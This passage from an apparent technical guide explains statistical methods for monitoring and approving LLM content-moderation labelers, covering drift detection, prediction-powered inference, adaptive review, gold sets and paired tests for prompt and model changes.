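In the earlier example, the labeler starts at 90% sensitivity and loses 1.5 points a week. If the team keeps recalculating a control chart's normal level from recent weeks, that level falls along with the labeler's sensitivity, and the chart is as useless as a week-to-week comparison. With a fixed normal level, 100 reviews a day and an alarm at 8 misses out of 35, the chart has a 53% chance of raising an alarm by the end of the fifth week, when sensitivity is down to 82.5%.

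The CUSUM with five-to-one scores is of little use in the early weeks because its total tends to rise only when the labeler misses more than one violating post in six (a sensitivity below 83.3%), and the decline doesn't reach this level until the fifth week. A CUSUM designed for a 5-point drop uses scores of about +7 and −1, so its total tends to rise once sensitivity is below 87.5%, which happens in the second week. The team can run both, raising the alarm line for each so that together they cause no more false alarms than one did. Shin and colleagues combine several e-processes in a similar way, by averaging bets that suit different sizes of change.

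An e-process with a fixed bet has the same blind spot as the matching CUSUM, and its accumulated evidence also shrinks during the early decline. Bets that adapt to past results are less affected, but they need time to adjust.

Monitors that average over the whole history are the slowest to detect a drop. If sensitivity was 90% for a year and then suddenly fell to 75%, the average since the start would take another 26 weeks to fall to 85%. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a model's answers began to get worse at step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The two monitors, one of which also used predicted labels, raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. Such monitors are suitable for proving that a limit has been exceeded. To detect a drop soon after it happens, a team should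 use a method that keeps earlier good results from masking recent bad ones.

### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

The right number depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm a degraded labeler does each day. Let D be the average number of days between false alarms, K the cost of an investigation, d the number of real drops per year, c the daily harm from a drop, and v the number of violating posts reviewed per day. With the first-order delay, the yearly cost is

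365K / D + dc × ln(vD) / (vI).

The first part is the cost of false alarms and the second is the harm done before detection. The total is lowest at

D = 365KvI / (dc).

Suppose an investigation costs $2,000, the example labeler has two 15-point drops a year, and the team reviews 100 posts a day. Each drop lets through 150 more violating posts a day. If these are spam and each does $1 of harm, the best choice is to accept one false alarm about every three years, which gives a detection delay of 19 days. If each does $10 of harm, the best choice is one about every four months, with a delay of 14 days. In practice the costs are rough guesses, but a tenfold difference in harm changes the delay by only five days.

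Some harms, such as threats of violence, are hard to put a price on, so a team may prefer to decide first how long a drop may go undetected. Mei (2006) studied this reverse problem in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixing the required delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. If the example platform wants to detect the drop within ten days on average, 100 reviews a day give it 50 violating posts in that time. By the first-order formula, it would have a false alarm every 20 days. With 200 reviews a day, it would have one in almost three years. When a team needs both a short delay and few false alarms, adding reviews helps much more than moving the alarm line.

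## Reducing the reviews needed with automated predictions

At 100 reviews a day, people check one in 200 of the example platform's posts, but every post has an automated label. Most of these labels are right, so a team can combine them with the reviews to learn more from each review. The usual method is *prediction-powered inference*, which does not require the automated labels to be accurate.

### Correcting the average

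The team counts a violating post as 1 and a permitted one as 0. It averages the automated labels over all posts, then adds a correction from the posts that people reviewed:

estimated prevalence = average automated label on all posts + average of (human label − automated label) on reviewed posts.

In the correction, a missed violation counts as +1, a false positive as −1, and a correct label as 0.

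On a normal day, the example labeler marks 5.45% of posts. If people review 1,000 random posts and find 5 misses and 10 false positives, the correction is (5 − 10) / 1,000, or −0.50 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4.95%, compared with a true rate of 5%.

Suppose sensitivity falls to 75%. The labeler marks only 4.70% of posts, but reviewers find about 13 misses and 10 false positives in 1,000 new reviews. The correction becomes +0.30 points, which brings the estimate to 5.00%. Each additional miss lowers the first average and, in expectation, raises the correction by the same amount, so the estimate stays unbiased however bad the labeler becomes. The Rogan–Gladen correction with outdated error rates gave 4.16% in the same situation.

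Precision does suffer. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the human–automated difference divided by the number of reviews, which for yes-or-no labels is close to the share of wrong labels divided by the number of reviews. With 1,000 reviews, the standard errors are:

| Method | Healthy labeler | After the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | 0.69 points | 0.69 points |
| Reviews plus automated labels | 0.38 points | 0.47 points |

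*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave the method its name, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". The method requires the reviewed posts to come from the same population as the rest, which a random draw from the day's posts ensures. If some posts are more likely to be reviewed than others, the team has to weight the differences accordingly.

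The reviews also have to be current. If the team added last month's average correction of −0.45 points to today's 4.70%, it would report 4.25%. The method treats human labels as the truth, so reviewers' mistakes carry over into the estimate.

The estimate stays correct when the labeler gets worse, so it cannot reveal silent degradation. The correction does change, from −0.45 to +0.30 points on average. But detecting that change takes about 1,850 reviews, compared with 660 to detect the fall in sensitivity, because false positives add noise to the correction.

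### When automated labels add noise

The basic method is worse than human reviews alone when wrong labels outnumber violations. If only 0.5% of posts were violating, the example labeler would mislabel about 1.05% of posts, and using its labels would double the variance.

A later version, called PPI++, gives the automated labels an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = average human label on reviewed posts + λ × (average automated label on all posts − average automated label on reviewed posts).

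Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the automated labels. When there are far more automated labels than reviews, the best λ is the covariance of the human and automated labels divided by the variance of the automated labels. For the healthy example labeler, this ratio is 0.82.

"PPI++: Efficient Prediction-Powered Inference" states that its method always improves on using human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this holds only for large samples, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few reviews. If the data follow a bell curve, the method helps only when the correlation between human and automated labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of reviews. With 100 reviews, that threshold is about 0.10. The example labeler's correlation is 0.85, so this mainly affects teams with a weak predictor or very few reviews.

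Choosing λ and calculating the estimate from the same reviews also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. One can avoid this by splitting the reviews into two halves, using each half to choose the λ for the other, and averaging the two estimates. Splitting raises the required correlation for 100 reviews to about 0.14.

### The R² formula

The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between human and automated labels. It measures the share of the variation in human labels that the automated ones explain. Let n* be the number of reviews that the team would need without automated labels, and N the number of items with automated labels. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of reviews gives

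n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R²n*/N).

Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without any automated ones, and R² is 0.70. The formula gives 65 human ratings if the team adds 2,000 automated ratings, and 93 if it adds 400. The number of human ratings needed cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many automated ratings the team adds.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, reach the same rule of thumb, that automated labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R². They also show that for yes-or-no labels, no other asymptotically unbiased method can gain more from the same predictions. In their simulations, most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 unlabeled items per human label.

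A team can calculate R² from the labeler's error rates before it plans a study. With θ for prevalence, r for sensitivity and m for the share of posts that the labeler marks, Chen and colleagues' formulas reduce to

R² = θ(r − m)² / [(1 − θ)m(1 − m)].

The table applies this to a labeler with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Prevalence | R² at 90% sensitivity | R² at 75% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
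| 50% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At 5% prevalence, a study that would need 1,000 human reviews on their own needs only about 280 when it also uses the healthy labeler's 20,000 daily labels. At 0.1% prevalence, automated labels reduce the number of reviews needed by at most 7%, because more than nine-tenths of the posts the labeler marks are false positives.

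A model can rank items well and still save very few labels when positives are rare. Chen and colleagues found this in a collection of skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Detecting a change of one percentage point in that share required 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without predictions and 1,296 with the best of three models, although that model scored a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time. By contrast, in a study of two common types of pancreatic cell, a model with an R² of 0.98 cut the number of labels from 785 to 306.

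The formula also assumes R² stays the same. If the example platform plans for 280 reviews and sensitivity then falls to 75%, R² drops from 0.73 to 0.58. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is only as precise as one from about 650 human reviews alone, rather than the planned 1,000. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot study can cause the same shortfall by overstating R², and recommends planning with a conservatively low R².

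### Predicting the labeler's own mistakes

So far, the goal has been to estimate how many posts violate the policy. The labeler's output helps directly with this because it predicts the human label. To check the labeler, the team has to estimate how often it is wrong, and for that they need a prediction of its errors. An automated label of "permitted" doesn't indicate whether that label is a mistake.

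Either the labeler's confidence score or a second model can serve as the predictor. Suppose a second model, also with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, labels every post on the example platform. The team treats a post as a suspected miss if the second model marks it and the labeler doesn't. If the two models make independent mistakes, the second one finds 90 of the labeler's 100 misses, but it also wrongly marks 188 of the 18,810 posts that the labeler correctly left alone. The R² between suspected and actual misses is only 0.29, so the second model reduces the reviews needed to estimate the number of misses by about 29%.

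If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the number of reviews needed barely falls. When the second model finds only 30 of the 100 misses, R² falls to 0.04. Correlated mistakes are common among LLMs, so a team should measure this R² on its own reviews before counting on any reduction.

A prediction of rare errors is usually more useful for deciding which posts to review than for adjusting the estimate afterward. In the earlier example, reviewing the riskiest tenth of unmarked posts more heavily halved the number of reviews needed. If the team instead reviewed a uniform sample and used membership of that tenth only to adjust the estimate, it would save about 3% of reviews, because the sample would contain hardly any misses and the adjustment cannot make up for that.

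### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (ICML 2026) applies the method to a continuing check. At each step, the monitor receives a few items with human labels and many without. A second model predicts the correct answers for all of them. The monitor estimates the deployed model's error rate by comparing its answers with the predicted ones, then corrects the estimate with the human labels.

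The monitor averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and subtracts a margin for chance variation to get a lower limit on the average error rate. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the normal error rate plus a tolerance the team has chosen. The margin covers all steps at once, so the team can check after every step. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model's predictions are useless, though the default setting allows a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

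In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several public test collections. At each step, the monitor received one human-labeled question and 15 unlabeled ones. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered incorrectly. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280.

| Source of predicted answers | Average step of the alarm |
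|---|---|
| None (human labels only) | about 530 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 |

With the best predictor, the delay after step 280 fell from about 250 steps to 170, or by roughly a third. With the weakest, it fell by less than a tenth. Shared mistakes may partly explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B belongs to the same family as the model whose failures defined the difficult questions.

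These results come from a version that adjusts the weight on the predictions using the previous 60 steps. With a fixed weight of 1, alarms came 11 to 21 steps later, and the weakest predictor hardly helped.

In a test on images, the monitor used the deployed model's own confidence instead of a second model, and it raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for human labels alone. In another image test, a monitor without human labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

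This kind of monitor averages over the whole history, so it is still slow to detect a sudden drop. A team should therefore keep the CUSUM on its human reviews and use the monitor as a second check. The gain would probably be smaller for yes-or-no moderation labels with rare violations than in this experiment, where wrong answers were common.

### Should the system choose what people review?

Adaptive review uses earlier reviews to set each new item's chance of selection. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether this is worthwhile.

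Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, report that their method substantially reduces the number of human reviews needed. The method uses past reviews to estimate how uncertain the human label is for each kind of item, given all the information available before the review. It then sets the chance of review in proportion to that uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. If an item has a probability q of a positive human label, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q = 1/2. Every item keeps a minimum chance of review, and the estimate weights each review according to the item's chance of being reviewed.

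One test estimated how often an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with human choices between pairs of chatbot answers in the Chatbot Arena dataset. Verdicts from three cheaper judges were available for every pair. To produce a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, the new method needed about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. The intervals are built from e-processes, so they remain valid no matter how often the team checks the results.

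The 21% saving is relative to an existing method that was also adaptive, so it does not show how much a team would gain over reviewing at random. The new method also combines the judges' verdicts differently. In a simulation that kept the estimation method fixed, adaptive selection alone needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform review. The researchers made human labels much less predictable for a fifth of the items in that simulation, which favours adaptive selection.

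Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found no clear advantage for an earlier adaptive method by Zrnic and Candès. That method sets each item's chance of review by mixing a chance based on the model's estimated uncertainty about the item with a chance that is the same for every item, and Zrnic and Candès weighted the two equally. When Sfyraki and Wang gave every item the same chance of review, the confidence intervals were about as narrow, and often slightly narrower. They tested this on survey responses, politeness ratings, wine reviews and one artificial dataset, with people labeling 15% to 40% of the items.

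Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a constant review rate is best, but only among rules that set the chance of review before looking at the current item. Such a rule can use past results to review more today than yesterday, but it cannot give a post a higher chance of review because that post is difficult. The proof therefore doesn't rule out gains from choosing items by their uncertainty. The evidence against such gains comes from experiments on four datasets.

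The two papers' results are compatible. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, choosing items by the judges' average uncertainty did about as well as uniform review, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse. Using human labels to learn which items had hard-to-predict human answers did help. LLM judges can all be confident about an item and still be wrong, or disagree about an item that people find easy.

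Even perfect knowledge of this uncertainty helps only if it differs a lot between items. If σ is the standard deviation of the human label for an item, choosing items in the best proportion reduces the variance that comes from reviewing only a sample by the fraction

1 − (average σ)² / average of σ².

Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 30% of one half of a collection and 46% of the other, for an average of 38%, as on Chatbot Arena. σ is then 0.458 and 0.498, and the best allocation saves only 0.2% of reviews. For the unmarked posts on the example platform, it saves about half, because most misses are in the riskiest tenth. Adaptive review could therefore help more with rare violations than it did in the published tests. Gao and colleagues did not test this on real data, because the averages they estimated in their three real datasets were all between 0.52 and 0.62.

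Both papers assume that the mix of items and the correct answers stay the same over time, and that human labels contain no mistakes. The first assumption is a serious problem for monitoring, because a rule learned while the labeler was working well assigns few reviews to the kinds of items the labeler used to handle reliably. Suppose the team reviews 20% of the 4,600 posts that the rule rates most uncertain and 0.5% of the rest, about 1,000 a day. If the labeler degrades and its 150 new misses are all among the posts reviewed at 0.5%, reviewers find fewer than one of them a day on average, and each one found counts as 200 in the estimate. A uniform sample of 1,000 would contain seven or eight.

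A team that wants the savings can choose half of its reviews uniformly at random and the other half with the adaptive rule. On the example platform, every post then has at least a 2.5% chance of review, so reviewers find about four of the new misses a day, and no reviewed post counts as more than 40 posts.

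## Gold sets and the thresholds that prompt, model and policy changes must pass

How well a gold set protects against a bad prompt or model depends on which items it contains and on the rule a change must satisfy.

### Building a gold set

Tian and colleagues describe a hierarchy at Pinterest in which policy experts write and interpret the rules, and specially trained reviewers label the gold items and settle disagreements. These people are expensive, so the gold set is small, and the choice of items matters a great deal.

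Suppose the example platform wants a gold set of 500 violating and 500 permitted posts. With uniform sampling, experts would need to label about 10,000 posts to find 500 violating ones. Pinterest instead collects candidates from sources such as user reports and its prevalence samples, and software picks the ones that would add most to the set.

Pinterest measures how varied a gold set is by its *semantic coverage*. One model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and another sorts the embeddings into 256 clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one gold item, so a set with items in 200 clusters has 78% coverage.

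A separate measure, *distributional divergence*, compares the gold set's mix of content with the live mix. If P is a cluster's share of the gold set, Q its share of live content and M the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

Divergence is 0 if the gold set and live content have the same mix of clusters, and 1 if they have no clusters in common. For example, if there are only two clusters, which make up 95% and 5% of live content but 50% each of the gold set, divergence is 0.21. Pinterest deliberately includes a larger share of rare and borderline content in the gold set than users normally see, so a high figure is not a defect.

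Pinterest chooses new items for the gold set by training a model to estimate the probability that a candidate is already in the set, based on its embedding. Candidates with low estimates go to the experts first. If the chance of selection is inversely proportional to the estimate, a candidate with an estimate of 2% is 25 times as likely to be chosen as one with an estimate of 50%.

These measures can miss gaps. One item is enough to make a cluster count as covered, and a model that compares images may not flag a new coded insult under an ordinary photo as new. A team should therefore also add items by hand, such as posts that caused past incidents. According to Saberidokht in *From weeks to a day*, Airbnb samples by traffic for the small test set that it runs through its whole production system, and adds extra items from less common languages and input types as well as cases from earlier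 incidents.

When the experts finish a batch, Pinterest publishes a new version of the gold set and leaves the old versions untouched. Every label refers to a fixed version of the policy. After each publication, Pinterest automatically recalculates coverage and divergence and tests the human and automated labelers in use.

### Why the gold-set score is not the live error rate

Half the posts in the example gold set violate policy, compared with 5% of live posts, so the same labeler gets very different scores on the two.

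| | Balanced gold set | Live posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy labeler | 94.5% | 98.55% |
| Accuracy, sensitivity down to 75% | 87.0% | 97.80% |
| Precision, healthy labeler | 98.9% | 83% |

The balanced set makes the loss of sensitivity much easier to see, but it greatly overstates precision because it contains so few permitted posts that the labeler could wrongly flag.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate depend on how hard the items are, but not on the share of items that are violating. Suppose 1,000 of the platform's 19,000 permitted posts are borderline, and the labeler wrongly marks 10% of these and 0.5% of the rest. That gives 190 false positives, a rate of 1%. If half of the permitted items in the gold set are borderline, the same labeler's false positive rate there is 5.25%.

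Weighting the gold items so that each cluster counts in proportion to its share of live content would remove some of the difference, but the items within each cluster would still not be a random sample. A team therefore needs the validation sample to estimate the live error rate, and the gold set to compare versions on identical material.

### Two recurring tests

Pinterest regularly reruns its labeler on the newest gold items to detect changes in content, and on the gold set version used for the original baseline to detect technical faults. If performance drops significantly on the newest items, Pinterest investigates immediately and may change the prompt.

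Pinterest picks new items for being unlike the existing ones, so a labeler may show such a drop even if live content has not changed. A fairer comparison is with the labeler's results on earlier batches when those were new. If sensitivity on the last three batches was 88%, 87% and 89%, a result of 74% on the newest batch suggests a real change in content, which the validation sample can confirm.

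Testing the fixed version for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% takes 33 violating posts. A balanced set of 66 items contains that many, but a uniform sample of live posts would need to include about 660 posts.

Small changes in scores are normal. At Airbnb, an LLM judge's scores differ by about 1% between runs on the same data. The company reduces this noise by storing each score and reusing it whenever the item, the output and the judge's settings are the same. This works well for comparing candidate models, but the team has to turn it off for the fixed test. Otherwise it will get the old labels and conclude that nothing has changed.

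Microsoft's *Track quality over time*, a guide for product teams, recommends rerunning a stable set of prompts but warns that an evaluation that always passes no longer tests meaningful risk. A team can follow both pieces of advice by versioning the set, adding harder items to each new version while keeping one old version as the anchor set.

### Approving a new prompt or model

A change should go through six steps before the platform uses its labels:

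1. Write down the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results, with separate limits for sensitivity and the false positive rate.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same gold items, using live settings. Count unreadable outputs as wrong.
3. Test whether the loss is below the limit.
4. Repeat the test for the languages and kinds of violation where a failure would do the most harm.
5. Ask a policy expert to read the items whose labels changed and to approve or reject the change.
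6. Run both versions on live posts and have people review the differences.

Using the same items for both versions matters because most items tell the team nothing about the change. If both versions are right about a post, or both are wrong, it cannot favour either. Let d be the share of items that change between correct and incorrect, and Δ the allowed loss. If the new version is really as good as the old one, the number of items needed is approximately

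n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × d / Δ².

Suppose 6% of items change, the allowed loss is 2 points, and the team wants a 5% chance of approving a version that is exactly 2 points worse and an 80% chance of approving an equally good one. It then needs (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 930 items. If the team tested each version on its own set, and both were 95% accurate, it would need about 1,470 items in each, or 2,940 in total.

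Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found larger savings in 40 comparisons of models from a public leaderboard, where the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. The saving grows as the two versions' mistakes overlap more. Kotawala also warns against adapting an ordinary sample-size calculator by multiplying its answer by 1 minus the correlation between the versions' results. In one case, this gave 515 items with three of the five common formulas and tools the paper checked, when the correct number was 1,028. The paper uses a two-sided test, which would raise the 930 in the example to about 1,180, but approval requires only a one-sided test because an improvement is no reason to reject a change.

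To apply the rule, the team counts the items that went from right to wrong, w, and from wrong to right, c. The upper limit on the loss is approximately

[w − c + 1.645√(w + c)] / n.

Suppose 56 of the 930 items change, 30 for the worse and 26 for the better. The observed loss is 0.4 points and the upper limit is 1.75, so the version passes. If 33 get worse and 23 get better, the observed loss is only 1.1 points, but the upper limit is 2.4, so it fails.

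A common mistake is to approve a change because the difference is "not statistically significant". If five of 100 items get worse and one gets better, the observed loss is 4 points and its upper confidence limit is 8, yet McNemar's test gives p = 0.22. With so few items, many serious losses would not reach significance.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend 100 items by default, which by the same formula is enough for an allowed loss of about 6 points. The test suites in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) have 30 cases per task, enough for an allowed loss of roughly 11 points. The paper presents them as quick checks to run on every change and notes that they are too small to estimate reliability in production.

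### Why a fixed pass mark is not enough

Many teams use a simpler rule, such as "the new version must get more than 90% right". The table shows how often a new version would pass if the old one was 95% accurate. The last column assumes that 6% of items (9% in the bottom row) switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the old version and the new one.

| True accuracy of the new version | More than 90% of 50 items | More than 90% of 930 items | Paired test on 930 items, 2-point limit |
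|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | over 99% | 80% |
| 91% | 53% | 84% | under 1% |
| 88% | 27% | 3% | under 1% |

On 50 items, a version that is 88% accurate passes more than a quarter of the time. Adding items fixes this, but it doesn't help with the case in the middle row, where accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. That version makes nearly twice as many mistakes as before, yet it is more likely to pass on the larger set because 91% is above the 90% threshold.

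A minimum score still has a place when a labeler is new and there is no old version to compare it with. Tian and colleagues give one possible requirement, a score for sensitivity minus false positive rate that is 5% better than a single non-expert reviewer's. None of the eight single-model configurations in their adult-content test met it. The best, GPT-5 with a balanced prompt, was 3.0 points below the reviewer on this measure, but 3.1 points above on F1. A team that chose its measure after seeing the results could therefore have approved or rejected the same labeler. (Pinterest's production systems combine several models.)

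### Separate limits and subgroups

The example platform's earlier tolerances were a 5.3-point loss of sensitivity and a 0.28-point rise in the false positive rate. If the labeler's answers change from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 10% of violating items, checking a 5-point limit on the loss of sensitivity takes about 250 violating items. Checking the 0.28-point limit on the false positive rate takes about 7,900 permitted items, even if the answers change on only 1% of them. Few organisations can pay experts to label that many, so the gold set can catch a large rise in false positives, but only the live comparison can rule out a small one.

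Each subgroup needs its own items. Checking that sensitivity in one language has not fallen by more than 10 points takes about 62 violating items in that language. Requiring a pass in each of five languages does not make it easier for a bad version to get through, but a version as good as the current one will pass all five tests only 33% of the time. Restoring that to 80% takes about 113 violating items per language.

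Financial firms face similar choices with models that look for fraud and money laundering. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes an approval process in which an LLM judge may go into production only if it agrees with people, gives stable results and is no worse than the existing judge on high-risk groups of cases. For written reports, which have no single correct answer, direct comparison of the old and new outputs is preferred to scoring each one separately.

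Statistics cannot replace the expert's reading of the changed items. In the passing example above, 30 items got worse. If 20 of them are threats of violence, the expert should reject the version even though its overall loss is small. Reading all 56 changed items takes an hour or two.

### Comparing both versions on live posts

A gold set can be misleading about how a change will affect ordinary content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed test set, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider collection.

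The example platform can run both versions on a day's 20,000 posts while still using only the old version's labels. If the versions disagree on 200 posts, people review only those, without knowing which version gave which label.

| | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Marked only by the new version | 45 | 62 |
| Marked only by the old version | 58 | 35 |

The new version misses 13 more violations, which lowers sensitivity by 1.3 points (upper limit 3.0). It makes 27 more false positives, a rise of 0.14 points (upper limit 0.23). Both are within the platform's tolerances.

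Reviewing only disagreements misses the mistakes that both versions make, but those mistakes count equally against both and don't affect the difference between them. Because only disagreements need review, 200 reviews can check a limit that would otherwise take thousands of gold items. The team should spread the reviews over a week or more, since a single day may be unusual.

### Tuning prompts on the test items

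Pinterest's engineers change a prompt, test it on the gold set, and repeat until it meets the target. This improves the prompt quickly, but the final score is too high because some of the apparent improvement is luck.

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on 930 items, and any two of them differ in correctness on 6% of the items. The best score will be about 1.1 points above the prompts' true accuracy, which is more than half of the allowed 2-point loss. The prompt may also pick up rules that fit only particular gold items.

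The remedy is to split the gold set into one part for tuning and another for the final test, and to keep the test items out of the prompt's examples. *Goldsmith* (2026), which describes a system for improving the definitions LLMs use for labeling, similarly excludes from its scores the 15 items used for calibration and the 193 that people corrected.

Even a separate test part becomes less reliable with repeated use. A version that is exactly 2 points worse passes 5% of the time, so if a team submits five such versions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 23%. The team should record every attempt, including failures, and regularly replace some of the test items with new ones.

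### Small losses that add up

With a gold set of 930 items and a 2-point limit, a version half a point less accurate than the current one passes 59% of the time. If ten such updates pass in a row, accuracy falls by 5 points.

Drug regulators call this *bio-creep*. A series of new drugs, each "not much worse" than the one before, can end with one that hardly works. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether the same could happen to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software without a new review each time, if they agreed in advance on the kinds of changes and how to test them.

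In one simulation, each new model lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) and gained 1.25 points on the other, alternating between the two from one update to the next. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule allowed a loss of 5 points and compared each model only with the last approved one, quality declined steadily.

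Comparing every model with the original instead has the opposite weakness. Once the software has improved, a new version can be much worse than the current one and still beat the original. In a simulation where models first improved and then alternately got worse and better, this rule did about as badly as approving every new version.

Feng and colleagues found that the decline stayed under control when a new model had to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version, with stricter limits on the number of mistaken approvals. But these stricter rules slowed progress. When models improved quickly, the final model under one of them was about 4 points worse than under the simple comparison with the last version.

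These rules also require a new model to be better on at least one measure, which stops manufacturers from making changes for their own sake. A team can apply the same requirement to optional changes, but not when its provider is withdrawing the old model.

The stricter rules worked poorly when the ranking of the models kept changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual safeguards assume the data stay the same. Moderation content does change over time. A practical compromise is to compare each candidate with both the current version and the best earlier one, and to have experts review the total change once or twice a year. If the team has stored every version's labels on the anchor set, the extra comparison requires no further labeling.

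### Changing the policy

When the written policy changes, the gold labels have to change first. Experts at Pinterest relabel the gold set under the new rules, so every item has an old and a new label. A chart of how many items moved from one category to another shows the new policy's effect before any labeler applies it. If the experts move far more items than the policy's writers expected, the wording probably needs revision.

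Suppose experts relabel the example platform's 1,000 gold items and 75 of the labels change. The current labeler had 945 items right under the old policy, including 70 of those 75. Under the new policy, its score falls to 880. The team then tests a new prompt:

| | Current prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 75 items whose label changed | 5 right | 65 right |
| 925 items whose label stayed the same | 875 right (94.6%) | 835 right (90.3%) |
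| All 1,000 items | 88.0% | 90.0% |

The new prompt scores better overall under the new labels, but it has become 4.3 points worse at applying the rules that did not change. The overall score is not enough to detect the loss in this example, though Tian and colleagues consider it sufficient for detecting such losses. A team should therefore report results separately for items whose labels changed and items whose labels stayed the same, and apply the usual allowed loss to the latter.

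A policy change also breaks the trend in any published metric. Suppose the labeler reports a prevalence of 5.45% in the last month of the old policy and 6.6% in the first month of the new one. To separate the effect of the policy from a change in the content, the team runs the new prompt on the stored sample from the earlier month. If this gives 6.3%, about 0.85 points of the rise come from the policy and 0.3 from the content. Pinterest periodically relabels past data this way to keep its figures comparable.

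Relabeling past samples works only if the platform has kept copies of the posts. By the time of relabeling, users or moderators will have deleted some of the originals, and the deleted posts are more likely than others to be violations. A sample restricted to surviving posts would therefore understate the past violation rate. Privacy rules may limit how long a platform can keep copies, so it should schedule the relabeling before it has to delete them.

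### Emergency fixes

If a new kind of threat is spreading, a platform may not be able to wait a week for approval. But a rushed fix can do more harm than the problem. In the example, a 15-point loss of sensitivity lets through 150 more violating posts a day, while a hastily written prompt that raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3% wrongly marks 380 more permitted posts.

Airbnb has a faster route for small corrections. Its engineers train a small set of additional weights to correct one bug instead of retraining the whole model, which takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. The correction must show no loss of quality in areas that experts have reviewed, and the system flags uncertain outputs for human review. The company then releases the correction to a small part of the traffic, and software automatically restores the old version if something goes wrong. The whole process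 takes less than a day. Saberidokht does not report how often these checks have stopped a bad correction.

Many small corrections can interfere with one another, so Airbnb combines those that affect the same inputs, retrains the model when too many have accumulated, and removes any that have gone unused for a set time.

For a labeler, the equivalent is a prompt change that applies only to the affected kind of post. The change should pass a short test on the anchor set and on examples of the new threat, and it should expire after, say, two weeks unless it has passed the full procedure. Returning to an earlier approved version is usually the safest emergency measure if the provider still offers that version and the problem comes from the new version rather than from new content.

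### When a provider retires a model

Many providers let customers stay on a particular model version instead of being updated automatically. Dobi and colleagues do this "when possible", but it only postpones the change because the provider eventually withdraws the version. Until then, faults in the provider's serving software can still affect the labels.

The team should start testing a replacement as soon as the provider announces a retirement date, because the paired test on live posts requires both versions. It should also save the old model's labels on the entire gold set and on a large live sample, because those labels will be the only basis for later comparisons once the old model is gone.

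If no replacement passes, the team can revise the prompt, try another provider, or have people label the categories where the new model fails. If the deadline forces the team to release a failed version, the team should record the expected loss, set a new baseline and mark the break in any published trend. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model with downloadable weights avoids the deadline, because nobody can withdraw that copy.

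### What to record

The team can make these comparisons only if it knows which version produced each label. For every daily run, Pinterest stores the sampled items, their weights and labels, and the versions of the prompt, policy and model used. It also stores measures of the estimate's precision and the cost of the run. The approval process in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* also records the dataset, the model's settings and the version of any LLM judge.

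A model's everyday name doesn't specify which version was used or how it was configured, so *Goldsmith* reports the provider's exact identifier, the month of access, the randomness setting and the limit on retries. For each approval, the team should also record the gold-set version, the allowed loss, the results for each subgroup, the number of earlier attempts and the name of the person who signed off.

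### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires annual reports on content moderation that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated labelers a platform uses. Small companies are exempt unless their platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms of that size must report every six months and break the figures down by official EU language.

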